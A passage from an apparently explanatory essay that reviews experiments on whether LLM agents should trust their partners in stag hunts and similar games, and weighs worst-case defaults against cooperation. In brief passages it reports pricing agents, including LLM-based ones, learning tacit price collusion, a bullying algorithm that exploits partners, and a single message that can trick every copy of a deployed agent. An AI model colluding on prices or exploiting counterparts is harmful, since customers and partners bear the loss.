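| Everyone sees everything | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents failed to coordinate because they reasoned about hidden information, and that losing the information itself did little harm. The second claim is well supported, but the prompts also differed in other ways. The prompt that described the arrangement told agents to consider what unseen players might have said and included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompt left out the number of players. In the top row, success was 30 percentage points lower with the longer prompt even though every agent could see every message, so wording alone mattered.

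The agents in the informed ring and star averaged 2.4 and 2.3 a round, less than the 3 they would have earned if everyone had hunted hare. In the ring, Llama and Qwen hunted stag 67 and 59 percent of the time, but Mixtral and DeepSeek only 7 and 8 percent. With partners like these, hunting hare was the best reply. But none of the agents was hostile, and the same four models always hunted stag together in the ring when their prompt didn't raise doubts about their partners. Warning agents about unreliable partners can therefore make them unreliable themselves.

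### Reports that change on the way

Liu, Dalton and colleagues studied a different kind of unreliability, in which software inverted some agents' choices. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, in groups of two, three or five copies of one model. Games lasted up to four rounds, and the agents took turns reporting a choice with a one-sentence justification. If an affected agent chose stag, the others saw a report of hare with a new justification, and the game counted the choice as hare. The agents didn't know how many of them had their choices inverted.

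In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, 97 percent of hunts succeeded when the software inverted one agent's choices. When it inverted four agents' choices, only 12 percent succeeded, but 78 percent would have succeeded if the game had used the agents' original choices. Most of the drop therefore came from the inversion itself, although the agents also became somewhat more cautious. Liu, Dalton and colleagues are right to insist on separating these effects, because a designer who looked only at the outcomes would blame the models for distrust they mostly didn't show.

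The honest agents trusted too much. Hunting hares always yielded 2, but in groups of five the honest agents averaged 1.70 a round with three inverted agents and 1.44 with four. If the game had carried out every choice as made, they would have averaged 3.22 and 3.03. Their prompt may explain some of this trust. They were prompted to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium, whereas agents in the four-player experiments were prompted to maximise their own scores.

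The software always inverted the report and the action together, so the experiment can't show how much harm false reports alone would do. But the honest agents did respond to reports. In a regression, they were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the earlier reports were "stag" than when none were.

### Ten copies of one model

Ilami and Heydari had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B play a group stag hunt for 20 rounds without exchanging messages. After each round, every agent learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many agents had chosen hare. They also let some agents see what particular others had chosen, varying the number of these links from 0 to all 90 possible, and ran each setting 12 times. They measured the group's total payoff, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before.

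Groups with no links earned 2,082 on average, and groups with every link earned 2,408. A group that always hunted stag would earn 2,566, and one that always hunted hares would earn about 1,540. The groups with no links therefore fell 19 percent short of the best total, and the groups with every link fell 6 percent short. The difference between them could be chance, because Ilami and Heydari found no significant trend across the seven settings they tried. The groups without links did slightly better in a comparison of individual runs, so a few bad runs probably lowered their average.

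These agents were very willing to trust. A group would earn a total of 2,082 if each agent independently hunted stag about 98 percent of the time, well above the 94 percent at which hunting stag is justified. But Ilami and Heydari chose the all-or-nothing rule because the model coordinated too easily under any other rule. They also told the agents in the prompt that everyone earns "far more" when the group coordinates on stag. The result is hard to compare with the complete failure of the mixed groups, because the agents in those groups had a different prompt as well as unfamiliar partners.

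### Making an agent more cautious

Adding one sentence to a prompt can make a model more cautious. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber (2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B on 15 layouts of a two-player stag hunt on a five-by-five grid. A shared stag paid 5 and a hare 1, so hunting the stag had the higher expected payoff if the partner was more than 20% likely to join. The prompt listed each hunter's distance from the stag and from the nearest hare. In one layout, the partner was one step from the stag and the example answer was stag. With "You are risk averse" added, the example answer for the same layout became hare. Both models chose hares more often under this instruction, though Mixtral already leaned towards them.

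Nobody's payoff depended on those answers. In a later test, the models moved around the grid next to a scripted partner. The description of the script is inconsistent, but on either reading the partner headed for the stag at least 30 percent of the time. Ignoring distance, hunting stag with it would average at least 1.5, compared with 1 for hunting hare. An agent that followed the instruction to avoid risk would have earned less than it could have, and would sometimes have left its partner with nothing.

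Experience from other games can have a similar effect. Madmoun and Lahlou prepared some agents for the ten-round public goods game with a series of shorter games in which defection pays. After each short game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a lesson that the experimenters added to the agents' prompts. Each condition had 29 or 30 trials. Agents averaged 211.7 tokens without this preparation and 153.6 with it. Agents that went through the same series but received bland lessons, such as advice to consider the options carefully, averaged 251.1. The strategic lessons were sensible for the short games, but agents applied them in a game where cooperation could have lasted. Madmoun and Lahlou call this learned pessimism and found it in 62 percent of the reasoning they examined, compared with less than 5 percent after the bland lessons.

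Information about the partner can also change how models choose. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similar their partner's decisions were to their own, and sampled each decision 10 times. In the two-player stag hunt, the score affected choices mostly when it was low. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, although a score that measured similarity might be a sensible guide to trust.

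### Caution or confusion

A model might hunt hare because it doubts that its partners will hunt stag or because it has misread the game. In the four-player experiments, the models seem to have understood the payoffs. El Mir and colleagues found that, for every model, more than 90 percent of the reasoning agents wrote before each choice referred to payoff calculations. The stated intention contradicted the choice in only 29 of 12,600 cases. In one of these, DeepSeek wrote that hunting stag was safest and then chose hare.

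The larger problem was how models interpreted the evidence about their partners. Mixtral and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned betrayal in 88 to 92 percent of their reasoning, while Qwen and Llama did so in only 16 to 21 percent. This is hard to reconcile with El Mir and colleagues' claim that honest agents detect betrayal within one round. After four failed hunts, one Qwen agent that knew the rules noted that the same player had hunted hares every time, but still wrongly took the group's encouraging words as a sign of growing trust.

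GPT-4o made the opposite mistake. In 8 of 13 trials in one set of groups and 4 of 14 in another, it hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. In one case, every player had signalled stag, but GPT-4o suspected that differences in capitalisation showed uncertainty. Hare turned out to be the better choice because there was a liar in the group, but the capitalisation was not evidence of that.

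These habits may not be stable traits. In the four-player groups, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched permanently to hunting hares in every trial. In groups of six, GPT-4o did so in 5 of 16 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 14.

A better test compares a model's choices with the best reply to what it has seen. Liu, Dalton and colleagues calculated when the earlier reports made hunting stag worthwhile, and simple versions of this rule matched 83 to 85 percent of 2,852 choices. Six of the seven models generally became more likely to choose stag as the reports became more favourable. Llama-3.1-8B's choices matched the rule only about 62 percent of the time and responded much less to the reports, so its hare choices are weak evidence of caution.

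*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses an even cleaner design. In one part, a model plays a six-player collective-risk game with five scripted partners. Because the partners' rules are fixed, the experimenters can calculate the exact best reply. They also test whether models choose dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the partners do. Choosing one is a sign of confusion, since no belief about the partners would justify it.

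### From stated payoffs to real deals

These games are far simpler than the tasks that companies give to agents. The prompt states every payoff, there are two actions, and players lose a few points if cooperation fails. An agent that buys supplies or shares a computing budget has to estimate what cooperation is worth, and it may be able to check a partner's record, ask for a deposit or start with a small order. These safeguards should make caution less necessary, while uncertain payoffs could make it more attractive. The experiments can show how models react to a known threshold, but not how well they would find it themselves.

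Many of the models are also old. Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and cooperation can change greatly between versions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports cooperation rates of 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini, 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano and 48.4 percent for GPT-5.4, while Google's models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over several generations. The study's 25 models differed much less in coordination games, with rates from 62 to 85 percent. In negotiations, models that often cooperated demanded about as much as models that rarely cooperated.

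Experiments with buyer and seller agents are closer to deployment, but they have mostly measured losses other than those from worst-case play. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents in a supply chain with a benchmark in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a trade would create value. Agents can fall short of this benchmark through distrust, hard bargaining or miscalculation, so the shortfall alone doesn't show how much surplus is lost to distrust. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studies consumer purchases and attributes financial losses to using a less capable agent than the other side's and to anomalies in the models' behaviour.

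An experimenter could measure the surplus lost to distrust by pairing the same buyer with the same honest seller many times, and telling the buyer in some pairings to assume that sellers cheat. If the buyer values an item at $100 and the seller can supply it for $60, each failed deal loses $40 of joint surplus, whatever the price would have been. The difference in failure rate between the two conditions, multiplied by $40, would give the average loss per pairing.

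## When worst-case play is worth its cost as a default

A company that deploys a buying agent can't investigate every seller, so it chooses one rule in advance for thousands of counterparts, some honest, some dishonest and some running the same software. Maximin suits this situation because it needs no estimate of who the counterparts are. Every other rule needs one, and how accurate that estimate has to be varies widely between games.

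### How likely cooperation has to be

The table lists the break-even probabilities from the games above. The third column uses only the agent's own payoff, and the last column uses all players' combined payoff. In games with more than two players, the figure is the probability that all the others cooperate.

| Game | Cooperative choice | Threshold, own payoff | Threshold, everyone's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
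| Stag hunt (5, 2, −5) | Hunt stag | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Ten levers, one paying 0.9 | Pull the odd lever | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Minimum effort, 15 players | Effort 7 instead of 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | Tit-for-tat | 0.06 | 0 |
| Four-player stag hunt | Hunt stag | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Ten-player stag hunt | Hunt stag | 0.60 | 0.06 |

In the stag hunt, counting the partner's payoff adds 10 to the agent's own gain of 3 from joining a willing partner. The loss of 7 doesn't change, because a partner that hunts hares gets 2 either way. The threshold therefore falls from 7/(3 + 7) to 7/(13 + 7). The difference between the two thresholds is larger in the group games because each cooperator helps many partners. In the lever game, both players always get the same payoff, so the threshold doesn't move.

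The threshold of zero in the prisoner's dilemma is a little misleading because it includes the exploiter's gains. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat scores 1 point less than defection would, but the defector gains 4, so the total rises even when the agent is exploited. A developer has no obvious reason to count that gain. If the developer counts only the payoffs of the agent and its cooperative partners, the threshold is 1/38, or about 0.03.

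Whose payoff should count depends partly on who the agent works for. If there is a one-half chance that the other hunter goes for the stag, the agent loses 2 on average by hunting stag, and its counterpart gains 5. A customer who pays for an agent to look after their interests could fairly object to that trade, but a developer whose agents serve customers on both sides of most deals would have good reason to make it.

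A deposit can get around this disagreement. If the counterpart forfeits 3 to the agent when it fails to turn up, the agent loses 4 instead of 7 by hunting stag alone, and its private threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.57. A deposit of 7 would cover the agent's entire loss.

### When the counterpart runs the same default

An agent deciding for itself takes its counterpart's behaviour as given. A developer choosing a default can't do that if some of the counterparts are copies of its agent, because the default changes how both sides play.

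Suppose a share s of counterparts are copies of the agent, and the rest hunt stag with probability r. If the default is to hunt stag, a partner does the same with probability s + (1 − s)r, which has to exceed 0.70 for that default to beat worst-case play. Copies therefore have to make up more than 40 percent of counterparts if the rest hunt stag half the time, and more than 70 percent if the rest never do.

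If an agent meets enough copies of itself, cooperation can be the better default even in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where an individual agent always does better by defecting. If all outsiders defect, defaulting to cooperation earns 3 against copies and 0 against everyone else, while defaulting to defection earns 1 against everyone, so cooperation is better once copies make up more than a third of counterparts. If all outsiders cooperate, defection earns 5 against them, and copies must make up more than half of counterparts for cooperation to be better.

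This makes a strong case for cooperative defaults in a market that a few developers dominate, but copies of the same agent don't always do well together. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, ran eleven algorithms against each other and found that most earned less against their own copies than against other algorithms. Some of the worst results came from dispersion games, which reward players for choosing different actions. Two copies of fictitious play, which replies to the other side's average past behaviour, could make the same choice round after round and get nothing. In the two-action version, two maximin players would each choose at random with equal odds and succeed half the time.

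### The case for caution

Some counterparts are hostile, and trusting agents can lose everything to them. *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies* (Kretchmer and Crandall) studies this in the Junior High Game. Ten players start with a popularity of 100 and spend tokens each round. Giving tokens to another player raises that player's popularity, keeping them protects one's own, and using them to attack steals someone else's. The scripted attackers keep all their tokens in the first round, which lets them recognise each other, and then all attack the weakest outsider. Two of them can dominate eight players who fail to coordinate.

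Earlier agents that evolved without attackers cooperated well with each other and with people, but attackers typically drove their popularity to zero. When the same kind of agent evolved alongside attackers, it learned to keep about 90 percent of its tokens. It then eliminated 99 percent of the attackers, although its own average popularity fell from 100 to about 72 over 30 rounds, a large loss but much smaller than falling to zero.

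Break-even probabilities also assume that a developer cares only about averages. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each playing one stag hunt, and each partner has an 80 percent chance of hunting stag. Hunting stag earns a total of 3,000 on average, while hunting hare guarantees 2,000. If the partners decide independently, the total from hunting stag will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 3,000. But if all the partners run the same outside model, they may all succeed or fail together. The company then has an 80 percent chance of gaining 5,000 and a 20 percent chance of losing 5,000. The average is still 3,000, but a company with reserves of 4,000 would go bankrupt one time in five.

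Someone who finds a message that tricks one copy of an agent can send it to every other copy, so losses that look small and independent in testing may happen together after deployment.

A default also affects which counterparts an agent meets. An agent known for cooperating unconditionally is an attractive target, and learning algorithms find such targets without being told to. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms in repeated games with two players and two actions each. One of them, Bully, presses for the outcome it likes best and relies on its partner to give way. It had the highest average payoff in games of 50,000 rounds. When S++, the best algorithm overall, plays a copy of itself, it tries bullying first and turns to fair strategies only when that fails.

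People may also treat machines worse than they treat each other. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier findings that people are more likely to lie and cheat when they think they are dealing with a machine, and less likely to cooperate with one in a prisoner's dilemma. If so, estimates of cooperation based on human pairs would be too high for an agent dealing with people.

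### The case against caution, with replies

The most obvious objection to a worst-case default is that it protects the agent but harms others, as it does the partner in a stag hunt. The cautious developer's best reply is that it can announce its default so that partners don't hunt the stag alone. This is a reasonable argument for publishing any default, but the pair still doesn't catch the stag.

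Another objection is that agents that learn among untrustworthy strangers learn to hoard, and then hoard even when nobody is attacking them. Kretchmer and Crandall tested this by training agents with two attackers present and varying their other companions, which were random members of the evolving population, copies of the agents themselves, or an even mix. The table gives the average final popularity of the plainest version of the agent.

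| Companions in training | Tested with two attackers | Tested with their own kind, no attackers | Tested with five human-like agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members | 81 | 123 | 114 |
| Half copies, half random | 136 | 240 | 174 |
| Copies only | 149 | 283 | 200 |

All three kinds of agent eliminated between 93 and 96 percent of the attackers. The agents that had trained with copies kept 44 percent of their tokens when attackers were present and only 12 percent when they weren't. Those that had trained with random companions kept 81 percent with attackers present and 62 percent without. The agents that cooperated with each other could also fight back together, so hoarding wasn't necessary for defence.

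Still, the attackers in the tests followed the same script as in training, which made them the easiest kind to prepare for. The human-like agents were a harder test because, in some games, a few of them grew strong and then eliminated the agents that had been cooperating with them. On average, the human-like agents finished with 321, against 200 for the agents that had trained with copies. This gap almost disappeared when the agents could send messages. A developer who wants to rely on cooperative training would need to test its agents against unfamiliar attackers and against partners that cooperate at first and then turn on them.

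"Assume the worst" is arguably a bad description of almost every counterpart, since few would hurt themselves to hurt the agent. But a counterpart can do damage without being malicious. Ganzfried (2022) points out in *Safe Equilibrium* that an apparently irrational opponent may have a different model of the game, have computed only an approximate equilibrium, or have settled on a different equilibrium. A software bug could also make a counterpart behave this way. These possibilities justify allowing for some bad behaviour, but not planning for it every time.

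### Surplus that comes from third parties

What two agents gain together should not be counted as a gain overall when it comes at the expense of someone outside the game. So far, both sides have counted it as one in every case.

The two firms described earlier face a price of 2 minus their total output and a cost of 1 per unit. In equilibrium they earn 0.222 together. If they cooperate, they cut their output, raise the price from 1.33 to 1.50 and earn 0.25, a gain of 0.028. Their customers buy less, pay more and lose 0.097, three and a half times what the firms gain. A high threshold for cooperation would therefore benefit everyone in this game except the firms.

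Pricing algorithms can learn this kind of cooperation without being told to. In a 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They kept prices high by punishing any price cut for a while, then returning to the high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on large language models also charged more than the competitive price, and that small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how much more.

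Tournaments of algorithms can reward this behaviour. Q-learning had one of the two highest scores in the pricing games that Zawadzki and colleagues used, but those scores measure the seller's profit, and the games don't include buyers. A test of "cooperation" in a market also has to count the effect on buyers.

Maximin does not reliably protect customers from monopoly prices, because two maximin firms can also end up charging them. Customers need a rule limiting which kinds of cooperation an agent may join. Competition law already sets such limits for human managers, and an agent that follows them can still cooperate fully on a delivery or a shared repair.

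### How worst-case learners did in tournaments

Michael Littman introduced minimax-Q in 1994 as a learning algorithm for zero-sum games. It estimates the payoff of every combination of actions and plays the maximin strategy for those estimates. The case for using it is much weaker outside zero-sum games. In *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (2001), Littman had the designer label the counterpart a friend or a foe. The algorithm is the same as minimax-Q if the label is foe, but if the label is friend, it expects the counterpart to help maximize the algorithm's payoff. In a stag hunt, the foe version hunts hares and the friend version hunts stag. The designer has to supply the label before play starts, so the algorithm does not settle which label should be the default.

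Zawadzki and colleagues later tested minimax-Q on a much larger scale. They generated 600 games with two to ten actions per player and had each of the eleven algorithms play itself and all the others in every game. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and they scored the last 10,000. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, Q-learning had the highest average at 0.714, and random play averaged 0.480.

Zawadzki and colleagues drew 10,000 random subsets of their results to check how firm their comparisons were. In every subset, some other algorithm earned more than minimax-Q against each of the eleven opponents. Minimax-Q is supposed to guarantee its security level, but it fell below that level in 28.9 percent of its runs, compared with 1.8 percent for Q-learning.

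Zawadzki and colleagues suspect that minimax-Q hadn't learned the payoffs accurately. Their settings allowed for about 400 exploratory moves, and a game with ten actions per player has 100 combinations to learn. Minimax-Q was especially weak against a copy of itself, where conservative play can leave many combinations untried, and it did worse in large games than in small ones. The tournament is therefore a poor test of how much surplus an agent that knows the payoffs loses by playing maximin. It is a good warning for an agent that doesn't know them, because a maximin strategy computed from wrong payoffs doesn't guarantee the computed minimum.

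None of the 25 algorithms that Crandall and colleagues compared was a pure worst-case learner, but some used maximin as one of several strategies. S++ chooses among strategies that include maximin, fair compromises backed by threats, and a simple learner. It considers only strategies that could reach its aspiration level, an estimate of the average payoff it can get. If its payoffs fall short, the aspiration level drops and more modest strategies become eligible. Crandall and colleagues ranked the algorithms on six measures, including worst-case performance, over games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. S++ came first or second on every measure. Manipulator, which also keeps maximin as a fallback, came second overall.

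These results support maximin much more strongly as a fallback than as an opening move. They also suggest that how an agent secures its guaranteed minimum payoff matters. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) proved that their learner M-Qubed is secure in every two-player matrix game, and found that it learns to cooperate with itself in many of them. In the 2018 comparison, its average payoff ranked fourth in games of 50,000 rounds but only twentieth in games of 1,000 rounds, which is still longer than most business relationships between agents will be.

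S++ was less successful with people. When a person played with S++, the pair reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 percent of rounds, though pairs of people also often failed. In a later study, Crandall and colleagues let players send simple messages, and mutual cooperation doubled, both in pairs of people and in pairs of a person and the algorithm. They attribute much of the algorithm's success with its own copies to the fact that it kept cooperating when cooperation was working and usually did what it had said it would do, which many people did not.

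### Rules between maximin and trust

Ganzfried's safe equilibrium lets a designer state how much bad behaviour to expect. With probability ε, the counterpart does whatever hurts the agent most, and otherwise it plays its best reply. The agent plays its best reply to this mix. When ε is 0 for both players, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and when the agent sets the counterpart's ε to 1, it plays maximin. Ganzfried suggests larger values of ε for driving or national security, where a mistake can kill people.

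In the stag hunt, the counterpart's most harmful action is to hunt hares. Hunting the stag together is still a safe equilibrium if ε, the probability of the hostile case, is at most 0.30, because a partner that is otherwise rational will then turn up often enough. The agent gives up its worst-case guarantee, since it gets −5 whenever the hostile case occurs. Hunting hares is also a safe equilibrium at any ε, so a developer can use the rule to judge when trust is defensible, but not to decide whether to trust.

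Ganzfried's example is Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each swerves 90 percent of the time. An agent can keep to that strategy if ε is at most 0.10. If its suspicion rises even slightly above that, it always swerves, and a rational counterpart will take advantage by driving straight. The agent then gets −1 every time, which is its security level.

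His other example is a security game in which a defender guards one of three targets. As ε rises, the defender switches from the Nash strategy to an intermediate one at 0.314, then to maximin at 0.569. Working through the payoffs shows that the defender averages −0.96 in all three cases. Maximin guarantees that against any opponent, while the Nash strategy can do as badly as −3.06 and the intermediate one −1.77. In this game, then, a defender might as well use maximin from the start.

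Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists. His proof splits each player into a harmful half and a rational half, turning a two-player game into a four-player one, and then applies Nash's theorem. Finding a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. His exact method took under a second on average for two players with 20 actions each, but nearly eight minutes for three players with five actions each. An agent would have to do most of this computation before it starts dealing with its counterpart.

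A simpler approach, and the idea behind ARCTIC's risk capital, is to cap how far the agent may fall below its security level. Ganzfried describes earlier work on zero-sum games in which a program responded to a model of its opponent under such a cap. For some settings, the program became much harder to exploit while giving up only a little of what it could win from the opponent.

In a single stag hunt, a cap is less useful. If the agent hunts stag with probability p, it risks 7p to gain 3p, so the ratio of possible loss to possible gain is 7 to 3 whatever the cap is. The table compares the cap with the other rules, including minimax regret.

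| Rule | Chance of hunting stag | Worst case | Own payoff, willing partner | Joint surplus forgone, willing partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Risk at most 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Minimax regret | 0.3 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| Safe equilibrium on the stag, ε up to 0.30 | 1 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

Each rule recovers about 1.9 points of joint surplus for every point at risk. The ratio is much higher in repeated games. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat risks 1 point and recovers all 37 points of joint surplus. A sensible default could therefore be to play cautiously in one-off deals and to trust with a small stake in relationships that are likely to last.

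However, the cap has to cover the whole fleet. If 1,000 copies may each lose 1 point, an attacker who finds all of them can take 1,000 points from the developer. An attacker could also open many short relationships and take the first point from each, so the developer would need to limit its combined losses to new or unidentified partners.

Some games have an option between worst-case play and full cooperation. Whiting and colleagues had pairs of people divide coloured blocks of different values over 15 rounds. When they couldn't communicate, most of the ten pairs settled for a modest split that needed little trust, and none managed the more profitable plan of taking turns with the best set. Pairs that could talk often took turns, and earned $1.08 a round, compared with $0.67 for pairs that couldn't. Pairs of robots running S# often found the profitable plan even without messages, but mixed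 pairs of people and robots frequently failed to cooperate at all. An agent that can't communicate with the strangers it deals with may earn more by offering the modest split first than by insisting on the most profitable plan.

### Published recommendations

Nobody seems to have settled on a number for how much trust an agent should start with. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of traits that researchers should measure includes an agent's "baseline assumptions" about unknown properties of other agents, its exploitability, and its ability to judge whether others are trustworthy. The foundation notes that the first two are connected, but it doesn't say which traits are desirable, since that depends on an agent's other traits and on where it operates. It also warns that current models may cooperate because they are bad at pursuing goals, so their good behaviour could be false reassurance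 about more capable agents.

Anthropic goes further in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which asks Claude to be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return and lets it treat them with suspicion once they turn adversarial. This is close to tit-for-tat, and the repeated games above suggest that it is a good starting point. It helps less in a one-off stag hunt, where a polite partner may still hunt the hare.
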